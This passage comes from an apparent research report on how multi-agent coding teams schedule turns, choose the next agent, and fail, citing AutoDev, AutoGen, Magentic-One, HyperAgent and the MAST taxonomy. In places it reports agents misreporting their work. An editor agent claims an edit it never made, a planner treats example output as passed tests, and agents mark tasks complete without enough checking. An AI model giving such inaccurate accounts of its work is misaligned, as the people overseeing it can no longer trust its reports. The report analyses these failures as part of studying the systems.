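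These savings also depend on how often the team changes agents. By default, Anthropic deletes stored text after five minutes without use. A developer that works without a break keeps its text in storage, but in a round-robin team the text might expire while the tester runs a slow set of tests. *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (2026) describes a more serious problem. If a simple cache holds only one agent's text, the system must process the next agent's prompt from scratch at every change. With such a cache, the models in the example would have to process 43,500 text tokens from scratch under round-robin, which changes agents eight times, and 13,500 under the token-based schedule, which changes agents twice.

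*Tokenomics* (Salim and Khatoonabadi, 2026) ran ChatDev with GPT-5 on 30 small programs. Input made up 53.9% of the text tokens on average, and the rest was visible output and the model's reasoning. Code review accounted for 59.4% of all text tokens, while writing the first version took 8.6%. The rereading in the formula is therefore a substantial part of such a team's token use, but it can be a smaller part of the bill, because at Anthropic's current prices an output token costs five times as much as an uncached input token.

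### When the developer's first edit is wrong

Suppose the developer mistakenly swaps day and month for every customer, including the Americans, in its first operation. Under round-robin, the reviewer can notice this after two operations. Under the token-based schedule, the reviewer doesn't see it until after five, when the developer has already adapted the form, the delivery page, the email and the documentation to the faulty function. Under a priority-based schedule that rechecks the ranks and puts the reviewer first, the reviewer can notice the mistake after one operation.

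The reviewer's early turns seemed unnecessary in the first version of the example, but here the reviewer uses one of them to find the mistake. Early turns are useful when the reviewer can judge unfinished code. The reviewer may spot a wrong date format after one edit, but can't tell whether a missing change to the delivery page is a mistake or something the developer hasn't got to yet.

Finding a mistake early doesn't necessarily save operations. If the mistake forces the developer to start again, the token-based team takes 13 operations: five before the first review, the review that rejects the patch, another five, a second review and a test run. The round-robin team loses only its first round of four operations, but it then needs the usual eleven, so it takes 15. Round-robin with these quotas is slightly slower even in the case that should suit it best.

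The result changes for a longer job with longer turns. If the developer needs 20 operations and has a quota of five, the round-robin team loses a first round of seven operations and then needs 28 more, or 35 in total. The token-based team needs 43, because the developer finishes all 20 operations before anyone looks at them. The quota therefore has to suit the job, because a short one produces frequent reviews of very little work and a long one delays reviews.

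These totals assume that the reviewer notices the mistake immediately and that a rejected patch goes straight back to the developer.

### Interrupted work and empty turns

A round-robin harness ends an agent's turn after a set number of operations, whatever the state of the work. The developer might rename `parse_date` and update one of the places that use it, then reach its quota before updating the others. The tester runs the tests on this half-finished version, and they fail. Its report adds text to the record about a fault the developer was about to fix, and the developer may respond to the report instead of continuing with its plan.

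Badly formed commands can make this worse. In AutoDev's single-agent test on writing code, the agent issued an average of 0.25 incorrect commands per problem, often because it mixed ordinary language with a command. If incorrect commands count towards the quota, one uses up half the developer's turn in the example.

Frameworks can avoid the interruptions by letting each agent finish its turn instead of stopping it after a fixed number of operations. In the current round-robin schedule in Swarms, which works this way, each agent acts once per loop in a fixed order, so three agents and four loops always produce twelve turns. Only an agent's final answer enters the shared record, so the record grows more slowly than if it included every operation. In the date example, the developer could make all five edits in its first turn, as it would under AutoDev's token-based schedule. In such a framework,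 "round-robin" describes the order of the agents but not the length of their turns.

Even when agents take whole turns, an agent may get a turn when it has nothing useful to do. AutoGen, an earlier Microsoft framework that AutoDev builds on, gives the turn to the next agent in a list and returns to the start after the last. Its `_round_robin_group_chat` module doesn't check whether that agent has any work. Without a stopping rule, the group also runs indefinitely. Swarms prompts each agent to build on the previous contribution, so an agent with nothing to do may well produce something anyway.

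Group chat is one way to organise agents in Microsoft's newer Agent Framework, and Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) declared it stable in July 2026. In Microsoft's guide to group chat, a copywriter and a reviewer take turns to write a slogan for an electric car, with a limit of five turns. The reviewer approves the slogan in the fourth turn, and the copywriter uses the fifth to say thank you and repeat the slogan. This wastes only one model call, but a developer agent with editing tools might use the extra turn to change code that the reviewer has just approved.

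### Completion tokens that come too early or never

A token-based schedule relies on each agent to judge when its own part is finished. If the developer issues its token after editing `parse_date` but before adapting the delivery page, the reviewer receives an incomplete patch. This is worse if each agent has only one turn, because the developer can't return to finish the work.

The harness also has to recognise the handover signal. Another example in Microsoft's group chat guide uses a token-based schedule, although the guide doesn't call it that. A function keeps choosing the researcher until the researcher's message contains "I have finished", and then chooses the writer. It would switch to the writer too early if the researcher wrote "I have finished the first half", and wouldn't switch at all if the researcher wrote only "All done".

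A third example ends the job when the reviewer's last message contains "approve". In the online shop, "I can't approve this patch because it breaks American invoices" would also end the job. A separate command such as AutoDev's `stop` prevents this misreading, but the agent still has to issue it at the right moment.

AutoDev's results suggest that agents sometimes don't signal that they have finished. The agent issued an average of 0.92 `stop` commands per problem in the code-writing test, so at least 8% of its runs contained none. Tufano and colleagues don't report how those runs ended. A limit on rounds can end a single-agent job without much harm if the code is already correct, but in a token-based team, a developer that never signals completion would prevent the reviewer and tester from acting.

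In *OpenCollab*, Hsu, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in teams whose lead agent decides when to delegate. Most of the leads that failed to delegate solved the task alone, and others used up their text tokens before delegating. Teams carried out their planned organisation in 47.2% to 97.2% of runs, depending on the model, tools, budget and other settings. These teams didn't use AutoDev's schedule, but their leads could also keep the work to themselves.

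OpenCollab's harness gives each role its own limit on text tokens and checks the remaining amount before every model call. In a token-based schedule, the agent normally decides when its turn ends, but with such a limit the harness can end a turn that goes on too long, as in round-robin.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, examined traces of lead agents that continued working alongside their helpers. The leads often acted on partial results or ended the job before the helpers had finished. Telling the leads to collect every report before proceeding removed the resulting loss in quality.

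### Low-ranked agents that never act

When a scheduler rechecks the ranks after every operation, a low-ranked agent may never get a turn, which computer scientists call starvation. For example, a developer agent with the highest rank can nearly always find another comment to improve or function to tidy. If the harness counts that as work, the reviewer and the tester wait until the job reaches its limit.

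Ranking the reviewer first can still leave the tester without a turn, because the tester acts only when the reviewer and developer have no work left. Each time the reviewer requests a change, the developer makes it, and the reviewer then has a new edit to read. A reviewer that keeps requesting changes could use up the entire budget, and the team would deliver an untested patch.

If the scheduler goes through the ranks only once, starvation occurs only when a higher-ranked agent fails to end its turn. But the ranks can still put agents in an unhelpful order. For example, a reviewer with the highest rank would act before there was a patch and would have no second turn to read it.

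Operating systems have the same problem when many programs compete for one processor. *AgentRM* (2026) adapts one of their solutions to agents. It places tasks in three queues, with user messages at the top, tasks for helper agents in the middle and background jobs at the bottom. A task begins in the top queue and moves down as it uses time and other resources. The system also moves long-running tasks up from time to time so that they don't wait forever.

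*AgentRM* divides access to models among separate tasks, but a software team could use the same method for roles. For example, the harness could give the tester top priority whenever four operations had passed without a test. In the date example, the tester would then sometimes run tests on unfinished code, producing an empty turn as in round-robin. Any rule that guarantees an agent a turn by a certain time can give it one before it has anything useful to do.

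Weights are another way to reduce the risk. The older Swarms guide gives an expert a weight of 5, an analyst 3 and an assistant 1. If the chance of speaking is proportional to the weight, the assistant gets one turn in nine on average. It has a 31% chance of getting none of the first ten turns, but it can still be chosen later. Random selection can also pick the tester before the developer has written anything, so this method suits a discussion better than a sequence of dependent edits.

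Swarms has since removed the priority and round-robin options from its group chat, although it still offers round-robin as a separate kind of team. Agents in the group chat now bid for the next turn, and Swarms lowers the bids of recent speakers so that one agent doesn't take every turn.

### What AutoDev tested

Tufano and colleagues used only one agent in their measured tests of AutoDev, so none of the above comes from experiments with its scheduler. The agent ran on a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and could edit files, search and run tests. With a single agent, all three schedules do the same thing because there is no other agent to call.

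AutoDev's agent solved 91.5% of the HumanEval exercises on the first attempt, counting a whole run of several operations as one attempt. An average run contained 5.5 commands, including 1.8 edits and 1.7 test runs. Tufano and colleagues compare this score with the 67% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 alone, but they didn't repeat that measurement on the version of GPT-4 that AutoDev used. Hong and colleagues got 81.2% from GPT-4 alone, so the benefit of AutoDev's tools and retries may be a good deal smaller than the 24.5 points in the paper.

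In the second test, Tufano and colleagues used a fairer baseline, the same version of GPT-4 without AutoDev. The task was to write tests for the HumanEval solutions. AutoDev produced valid tests for 87.8% of the exercises, against 75% for GPT-4 alone. This supports the idea that an agent benefits from running its work and correcting it, but it isn't evidence about the order in which several agents should act.

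The evidence for teams is a short remark in the discussion section. Tufano and colleagues had a developer agent and a reviewer agent work together on one complex bug, and they report, as a preliminary result, that the reviewer could identify the developer's mistakes before any tests ran. They don't name the schedule, give measurements or say how a single agent would have done on the same bug. They had left teams out of the main evaluation because the HumanEval exercises were relatively simple, and they planned to test teams on harder tasks later.

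No later study appears to have compared the three schedules on the same programming tasks. In the closest experiments, Mediratta and colleagues compare a single hand-off, repeated turns and simultaneous work by two agents with separate requests, and Samway and colleagues compare lead agents that wait for their helpers with lead agents that keep working. A direct test would give the same three agents the same tasks and change only the quotas, the completion tokens or the ranks.

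## Who chooses the next agent when the order is not fixed?

When the order isn't fixed in advance, a separate model that reads the record, the agent that has just finished, or an orchestrator with a written plan can choose the next agent. Specialists can also take tasks from a queue, or each agent can decide for itself when to contribute. All of these designs let a team skip turns it doesn't need, but most require extra model calls, and any of them can choose the wrong agent. Experiments on these designs usually change several things at once, so they offer little guidance on which method chooses best.

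### A model that names the next speaker

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a group chat in which a manager program repeatedly selects one agent, asks it for a response, and sends the response to all the other agents. The manager normally uses a language model to make the selection.

Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, the guide to a later version, explains what this model receives: each agent's name and short description, and the conversation so far. For the date bug, its prompt might contain:

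```
Agents:  developer (searches and edits the code)
         reviewer (reads patches and checks what else they affect)
         tester (writes and runs tests)
Record:  The user reports that French orders show the wrong date.
Task:    Choose the agent that should act next.
```

The model chooses the developer, which swaps day and month. After this result is added to the record, the model chooses the reviewer, which finds the broken American invoices. The model then chooses the developer again to add the `day_first` setting, then the reviewer for approval, and finally the tester. The repair takes five turns. A round-robin team with whole turns would have needed six, because the tester would have tested the first patch after the reviewer had rejected it.

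The selecting model reads only the agents' reports, not the repository. If the developer reports that it has updated the delivery page when it hasn't, the model will probably call the reviewer as if the patch were complete. By default, the model can't choose the same agent twice in a row, so a developer that ends its turn too early has to wait while another agent acts on the unfinished work.

Microsoft put AutoGen into maintenance mode in October 2025, according to Atlan's *What Is AutoGen?*, and AutoGen's introductory page now directs new users to Microsoft's Agent Framework. Agent Framework, which reached general release in April 2026, keeps the basic design of AutoGen's group chat. It also lets a full agent with tools choose the next speaker, according to Microsoft, so a designer could let that agent look at the files before it chooses. Two of AutoGen's original creators run AG2, a separate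 continuation of AutoGen.

### A reviewer with nothing to review

Suppose the user had written "Please check the dates on French orders". Because the reviewer's description contains the word "checks", the model might choose the reviewer first, before there is a patch. The reviewer might reply that it has nothing to read, which would waste one turn. Or it might read the existing code and approve it because it looks tidy. If the team stops when the reviewer approves, the job would then end with the bug still in place.

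A clearer description, such as "reads patches after the developer has written them", makes this mistake less likely. A rule in ordinary code can prevent it:

```
if no file has changed since the request:  choose the developer
otherwise:                                 let the model choose
```

AutoGen lets the designer write a function that either names the next agent or leaves the choice to the model. Microsoft recommends writing one when the prompt would otherwise need several conditions for each agent, and advises keeping the prompt especially simple for small models. In AG2, the designer can list which agents may follow which, for example by letting the reviewer act only after the developer. This leaves the model some choice, but the reviewer could still receive an empty patch if the developer ends its turn without editing anything.

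Wu and colleagues tested how the wording of the selection prompt affects the result. One prompt framed the selection as a role-play, while the other simply combined the roles, the history and the task. They wrote 12 tasks, such as writing a program to calculate the profit from buying Apple shares at their lowest price in 30 days and selling them at their highest. The group had an engineer that wrote code, a critic that reviewed it, an agent that ran it, and a stand-in for the user. They also tested a pair of agents, an assistant and a stand-in for the user.

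| Model | Group, role-play prompt | Group, task prompt | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11 of 12 solved | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The role-play prompt did better with both models, but a difference of two or three tasks out of twelve could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues write that it also led to fewer model calls than the task prompt, but their figures show slightly more (4.5 against 4 per task with GPT-4). Neither group followed a fixed order, so the test doesn't show whether choosing the speaker during the run is better than fixing the order beforehand.

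### Agents that hand over directly

A team can also let the current agent choose the next one. In Microsoft's description of hand-off orchestration, an agent transfers control to another agent with the right expertise. The harness could give every agent a list of the others and a command such as `hand_off("reviewer", message)`.

In the date example, the agents would act in the same order as in the group chat, but each would choose the next one and add a note about its work. If a test failed, the tester could pass the task straight back to the developer with the error message.

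An agent that chooses its successor has just done the work, so its record may include details that never reached the shared conversation. But it can also misjudge that work. A developer that considers the `day_first` setting trivial might send the final patch directly to the tester, and the reviewer would never see it.

Agents can also hand the same work back and forth without resolving it. Suppose the developer makes day-first the default, and an existing test for American invoices fails because it calls `parse_date` without the new setting. The tester hands the work to the developer and reports that the function returns the wrong date. The developer replies that the test should switch `day_first` off, and hands the work back. The tester's job is to report faults, not to adapt tests to the code, so it returns the work again. Changing either the default or the test would solve the problem,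 but neither agent has the job of deciding which to change.

Such a dispute soon uses many tokens. In the earlier token-based example, the models read 24,500 text tokens over seven operations. Ten more hand-offs, each adding 500 text tokens to a shared record, would bring the total to 102,000 with no change to the code. Sending the work to the reviewer or the user after the second return would be better than just limiting hand-offs, which would end the exchange but leave the test failing.

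Hand-off orchestration remains a current option in late 2026, as Microsoft declared it stable together with group chat.

### An orchestrator with a written plan

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an orchestrator that checks after every turn whether the agents are going in circles. It directs four specialist agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. *AgentX* (2025) points out that the orchestrator has only descriptions of these agents, like the model that selects the next speaker in a group chat. But the orchestrator also keeps two written records.

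The first is the task ledger, where the orchestrator lists the facts in the request, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. It then adds a plan that assigns each step to an agent. For the date bug, it might note that "03/04/2026" became 4 March, guess that `parse_date` puts the month first, and plan a search for everything that uses the function. Neither the orchestrator nor the agents have to follow the plan exactly.

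The second record, the progress ledger, contains the answers to five questions, which the orchestrator works through before each turn. During the dispute over the invoice test, it might contain:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the request fully satisfied? | No, a test for American invoices fails. |
| Is the team repeating itself? | Yes, the developer and the tester have each returned the test twice. |
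| Is the team making progress? | No. |
| Which agent should act next? | The reviewer. |
| What should it do? | Decide whether the day or the month comes first by default. |

Whenever the orchestrator finds repetition or a lack of progress, it adds one to a counter. In the experiments, once the counter exceeded two, the orchestrator considered what had gone wrong, revised the facts and the plan, and started again. All the agents also cleared their records. This removes the old argument from their prompts, but can also remove useful details. If the orchestrator hasn't noted why the first patch broke the American invoices, the developer might well write the same patch again.

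The ledgers are only as accurate as the orchestrator's answers. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o label the problems in the team's logs. The most common label was for agents persisting with unsuccessful actions, followed by tasks being marked complete without enough checking. The orchestrator should catch both problems when it answers the questions about repetition and completion, but it evidently often missed them.

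Fourney and colleagues also replaced this orchestrator with AutoGen's simpler group chat, and performance fell by 31%. The drop can't be attributed to the method of choosing agents alone, because the change also removed the plan, the progress checks, the detection of repetition and the explicit instructions to agents. The test used GAIA, a set of general research questions, such as which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. Magentic-One's coding agent writes a complete new program each time and, as Fourney and colleagues acknowledge, is poorly suited to projects with many files. The result therefore supports written plans and progress checks in general, but it isn't evidence about repairing an existing repository.

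The design has outlasted AutoGen. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes a version called Magentic, which lets the user limit the number of rounds, stalls and restarts. *Magentic-UI* (2025) keeps the progress ledger but asks the user to approve a new plan before the team continues. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, the ledger records a number, description, owner and status for every task. Software checks that the entries are complete and consistent, which makes it harder for an agent's vague language to hide a lack of progress.

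### Specialists that take tasks from a queue

In *HyperAgent* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a planner chooses only the kind of specialist, whereas the chooser in the designs so far names a particular agent. A navigator searches the code, an editor changes it, and an executor runs it. There can be several copies of each, and they take subtasks from queues.

To find everything that uses `parse_date`, the planner would publish a message in the navigators' queue. The message has one field for the context, such as the complaint about French dates, and one for the request, such as a search of the invoice code. A free navigator takes the subtask and runs it. A small language model then summarises the navigator's log and sends the summary to the planner, which decides what to request next. Meanwhile, a second navigator can search the delivery pages. A failed subtask goes back into the queue.

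The planner still largely determines the order. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026), which uses HyperAgent as a baseline, includes a planner prompt that prescribes a search, an edit and a test run, followed by further rounds until the tests pass. Phan and colleagues' records of runs show roughly this pattern, with most test runs towards the end. However, the planner sometimes called the executor in the first round to reproduce the reported bug before any agent searched for its cause, which a strict search, edit and test sequence would not have allowed.

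A queue protects against a specialist that crashes, but not against a badly written subtask. If the planner's subtask is to change a file that doesn't exist, every editor that takes it will fail. The summaries are another weak point. Phan and colleagues report that the planner sometimes ended a job because it wrongly concluded that the task was solved, and they suggest that details of the real test results may get lost between agents.

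Phan and colleagues tested the specialists by removing one at a time and giving its tools to the planner. They used 100 issues from SWE-bench and two configurations with different models.

| Team | Issues resolved, full version | Cost per issue | Issues resolved, cheaper version | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents | 27 | $1.79 | 24 | $0.48 |
| Without the navigator | 19 | $2.21 | 9 | $1.32 |
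| Without the editor | 12 | $2.32 | 11 | $1.49 |
| Without the executor | 22 | $1.87 | 16 | $0.76 |

Delegation helped in every case. It also reduced the cost, probably because the planner no longer had to keep every search and edit in its own record. But the experiment doesn't compare the queues with another way of assigning the same subtasks, so a planner that called each specialist directly might have done just as well.

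### Agents that decide for themselves

*ChatCollab* (Klieger, Charitsis and colleagues, 2024) does not use a central component to choose the next agent. People and agents share a Slack channel, and the harness adds every event to a common timeline. After a new event, each agent decides whether to write a message, produce a file or do nothing. When an agent begins to write, the others receive a notice that it is typing but can still send their own messages. Each agent pauses for a random 3 to 15 seconds between decisions, which reduces the number of model calls and gives people time to reply.

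With the date bug, the developer might respond to the user's message by editing `parse_date` while the tester responds by writing tests. If both decided to edit the function, the typing notice might not stop them. The agents could also stall if the reviewer waits for a patch while the developer waits for the reviewer to confirm which countries use the function. The harness prompts the agents only after a new event, so the stall could last until a person intervened. In Klieger and colleagues' experiments, a person playing the client could ask for a progress report if the work stalled.

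Klieger and colleagues give an example in which agents are free to act at any time, and the developer waits for a requirements document before writing code. The prompts already fixed this order. The developer's role description included an instruction to wait for that document, and the team's shared instructions listed the steps in the same order, although Klieger and colleagues stress that nobody had preset the behaviour.

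The evidence on code comes from one small program, a text version of tic-tac-toe. Klieger and colleagues ran each system at least ten times with GPT-4 and checked the results against 17 points on function and 3 on code quality. ChatCollab and ChatDev, which works through fixed phases, both met all 20. The task was too easy to show a difference between them, and the study did not test whether self-selection helps on larger programs.

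### What a free order costs

A free order mainly lets the team respond to what has just happened. A rejected patch can return to the developer without a useless test run, and a clear bug report can skip the design discussion. This matters more when nobody can predict the steps. Microsoft suggests Magentic for tasks the user wouldn't trust to a hand-built sequence, and recommends its sequential or concurrent patterns when the process should stay predictable. For the date bug, the shop already knows it wants an edit, a review and a test, so there isn't much left to choose.

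The table estimates how many model calls each design adds to the five-turn repair, not counting the agents' own work. It assumes that the planner in HyperAgent requests one subtask per turn, and that all three agents in ChatCollab respond to the user's request and to each of the five contributions.

| Design | Extra calls | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin with whole turns | 0 | None, but the tester takes a sixth turn |
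| Direct hand-offs | 0 | The agent names its successor as it ends its turn |
| Group chat | 5 | Select an agent for each turn |
| Magentic-One | 9 | List the facts, write the plan, check progress six times, and give the final answer |
| HyperAgent | 11 | Plan or check six times, and summarise five results |
| ChatCollab | 18 | Decide whether to act |

Choosing the next agent can take an extra model call, but a single turn can contain dozens of calls, so a group chat that avoids one long turn may save as many calls as all its selections use. Calls still add up on hard tasks. Fourney and colleagues estimate that Magentic-One can take tens of minutes and cost several dollars per task.

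Phan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between HyperAgent and a fixed procedure on software tasks. On 500 checked issues from SWE-bench, the full version of HyperAgent resolved 33.0% at an average cost of $1.82. Agentless, which takes a model through a fixed series of steps, resolved 33.2% for $0.34. On another set of 300 issues, HyperAgent resolved 26.0% and Agentless 24.3%. The systems used different models and tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order, but the freedom to choose the next step didn't guarantee a better result.

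A fixed order can also guarantee that certain steps happen. If the harness always calls the reviewer before the tester, no patch can skip review. A model that chooses the next agent may follow the same order in 99 runs and skip the reviewer in the next. Designers can combine the two approaches by fixing the important steps in code and letting a model choose the rest, as with the rule that calls the developer first.

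Faults are harder to trace when the order varies. If a French date is still wrong after a fixed sequence, the shop can read each agent's work in turn. After a group chat, it also has to find out why the model never called the tester, and the log may show only the name of the agent chosen instead. Magentic-One's progress ledger and the reasoning that ChatCollab displays to its administrator give the shop more to examine, but the logs can become very long. Fourney and colleagues found Magentic-One's logs so slow to read by hand that they had GPT-4o write a post-mortem of each task, and a mistake in that summary could lead the shop to look for the fault in the wrong place.

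## What goes wrong in role-based teams, and how often?

Agents in teams most often fail by repeating finished work, acting against their own reasoning, not noticing that the job is over, or ignoring part of the request. These four problems make up 53% of the failures that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) report from 1,642 traces in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Later studies often use their list of failures, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Its percentages are easy to misread and depend heavily on which teams and models produced the traces.

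### How people and a model labelled the traces

Cemri and colleagues identified failures by reading traces, without a preset list. Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and HyperAgent, and noted whatever went wrong. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts grouped similar problems until further traces produced no new ones.

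Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the list in the same way. In each of three rounds, they separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised unclear definitions. They reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. That is high, but it comes from 15 traces at most, and the annotators had spent about ten hours settling their differences. People who had only the written definitions might agree less.

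OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection, using the definitions and a few examples from the human annotators. On traces the experts had also labelled, it was 94% accurate, with a kappa of 0.77. Accuracy overstates the model's performance because most failures are absent from most traces. The model found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. These figures imply that only about 16% of the possible labels were positive, so a model that never reported a failure would have been about 84% accurate.

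Only half of the traces come from software tasks. ChatDev, MetaGPT and OpenManus wrote small programs such as chess or Sudoku, and HyperAgent repaired bugs from SWE-bench. In the other half, agents solved mathematics problems, answered general questions, or did everyday tasks such as rating songs in a music app.

### The fourteen failure modes

The definitions below shorten those of Cemri and colleagues. Added up by category, about 44% of the labels fall under system design, 32% under misalignment between agents, and 24% under verification.

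| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The team ignores a requirement or limit in the request | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent goes beyond its own role or behaves like another agent | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats finished work | 15.7% |
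| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent disregards recent events and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Misalignment | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when information is missing or unclear | 6.8% |
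| Misalignment | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| Misalignment | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| Misalignment | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| Misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what its reasoning supports | 13.2% |
| Verification | Premature termination | The work ends before the agents have reached the goal | 6.2% |
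| Verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it | 8.2% |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result but does so badly | 9.1% |

ChatDev did not follow the task specification when it wrote a version of Wordle, a game with a new five-letter word each day. The program chose its words from a fixed list. Even when explicitly told not to use a fixed list, ChatDev still produced one, along with new errors.

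A run of HyperAgent on pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows a mismatch between reasoning and action. The bug was that pylint printed a raw error report when a user typed an unknown option. The navigator found the cause and wrote out a suitable fix, but its message to the planner contained only the location of the code and some excerpts. The planner then began working out how to change the error handling, which the navigator had already done.

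In another run, on the plotting library Matplotlib, the navigator again thought of a possible fix but sent the planner only the existing code. Cemri and colleagues label this failure information withholding, although the behaviour is nearly the same as in the previous run. The exact split between the two modes, with shares of 13.2% and 0.85%, may therefore not be very reliable. The researchers found correlations of up to 0.63 between some modes and warn that the labelling model may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

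Verification also failed in the Matplotlib run. The executor wrote that its output was "just an example", but the planner thanked it for running the tests and treated them as passed. The printed code for a chess program by MetaGPT contains movement rules only for pawns. The tests for the other pieces checked that the program allowed legal moves, but not that it refused illegal ones.

An agent can also report work it hasn't done. HyperAgent's editor reported changing a function in Flask, a toolkit for websites. The executor's test then failed because the function didn't recognise the new setting. This failure is labelled premature termination because the editor ended its part before making the edit.

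*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three of MAST's failure modes (step repetition, lost history and conversation resets) presuppose a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. These three modes make up about a fifth of the labels. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to single agents that diagnosed faults in computer systems, and found that these agents also repeated tool calls and abandoned plans. Without single-agent traces for the same tasks, MAST can't show how many of its failures result from having several agents.

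Some failures happen before coordination begins. In *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams with strictly separated roles, the smallest open-weight models scored near zero. They often wrote tool calls that the harness couldn't parse, or used up their output limit on reasoning before making a call.

### What the percentages count

The table shows each failure's share of all labels, so the shares add up to about 100%. Step repetition accounts for roughly one label in six, but the proportion of runs that contain it can differ, because each run contributes one label for every kind of failure found in it. A single run can therefore contribute eight labels or none.

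He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, calculated per-run rates from the same data. At least one failure appears in 75.3% of runs. System design failures appear in 58.1%, verification failures in 55.2% and misalignment in 53.3%. Verification has the smallest share of the labels but affects slightly more runs than misalignment. A run can add at most three labels to the verification group, which has only three modes, compared with six for misalignment.

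The shares also depend on which traces are collected. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier version of MAST, drawn from just over 200 traces, in which the three groups' shares were 42%, 37% and 21%. In the larger collection, 200 runs with the small model CodeLlama 7B contributed 1,381 labels, or about seven each, while 200 runs with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder contributed about 2.5 each. A weak model therefore strongly influences the published shares.

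Cemri and colleagues also report how often teams fail at their tasks. The rates range from 41% to 86.7%, but each framework worked on its own benchmark, so the rates can't be used to rank the frameworks. ChatDev's failure rate alone varied widely by benchmark, from 75% on a set of small programs to only about 10% on the HumanEval exercises.

A run can succeed despite a labelled failure. In a comparison of successful and failed runs, the reported percentages for ChatDev fit 10 successes and 20 failures. Successful runs averaged 1.0 failure labels and failed runs 1.35. MetaGPT's figures are similar, though disobeying the task specification was twice as common in its successful runs as in its failed ones. Cemri and colleagues consider withheld information and not knowing when to stop especially "fatal" because they appeared almost only in failed runs. For ChatDev, the evidence is one run with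 withheld information and two in which agents didn't know when to stop.

A team's ability to recover from mistakes may matter more than whether it makes them. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading one another's. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. But agents persisted with a wrong view of the problem in 60% of the failed debates, compared with 8% of the successful ones. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures. The successful debates in this comparison included no coding tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to developer and reviewer agents.

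### MetaGPT and ChatDev fail in different ways

Cemri and colleagues had MetaGPT and ChatDev, both using GPT-4o, write the same 100 small programs. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and misalignment between agents, but 1.56 times as many in verification. They suggest that MetaGPT's standard procedures help its agents stick to the request, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases reduce its verification failures.

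They also report counts for two open-weight models. The table adds up the labels in each group for 100 runs of each team.

| Model and team | System design | Misalignment | Verification | Labels per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, ChatDev | 230 | 34 | 29 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, MetaGPT | 51 | 32 | 130 | 2.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B, ChatDev | 361 | 279 | 161 | 8.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B, MetaGPT | 304 | 139 | 137 | 5.8 |

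With Qwen, MetaGPT has 4.5 times as many verification failures as ChatDev, a much larger gap than with GPT-4o, and its advantage in misalignment almost disappears. With CodeLlama, MetaGPT has fewer failures in all three groups. MetaGPT therefore has fewer system design failures with all three models, but more verification failures only with GPT-4o and Qwen.

The MetaGPT in this study may also differ from the five-role version that Hong and colleagues designed. Cemri and colleagues say its agents include a coder and a verifier, and the trace they print contains an agent named SimpleCoder. A smaller team would have fewer documents to check the code against.

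### Two repairs to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, and tested it with GPT-4o on writing 32 small programs, such as a chess game and a body-mass calculator. They report gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, which they write as +9.4% and +15.6%. The task counts below follow from the percentages.

| Version | Small programs solved | HumanEval exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
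| Original ChatDev | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | 89.6% |
| Clearer role instructions | 11 of 32 (34.4%) | 90.3% |
| Changed workflow | 13 of 32 (40.6%) | 91.5% |

In the traces, the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with every requirement. The new prompts addressed this by giving the chief executive the authority to end conversations and explaining who reported to whom. They also told the tester to look for edge cases and not to settle for superficial ones. The three additional programs could therefore come from the clearer authority, the better testing instructions or both.

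The reason for the larger gain is less clear because the paper describes the change in two ways. The main text attributes the gain to checking the program against the overall goal. In the appendix, ChatDev loops until the chief technology officer confirms that the team has dealt with all the reviews, or until it reaches a maximum number of rounds. If these are the same change, the team got more attempts as well as another check. A fairer control would give the original team the same number of rounds.

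Three or five extra programs out of 32 could also be partly luck. Cemri and colleagues don't report repeated runs for ChatDev, but they ran a similar experiment six times with AG2, in which a pair of agents attempted 200 mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a new prompt that asked for step-by-step checking raised the score from 84.75% to 89.75%. Replacing the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.50%, which isn't a statistically significant improvement. With GPT-4o, both changes brought the score to about 89%.

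### Would better models be enough?

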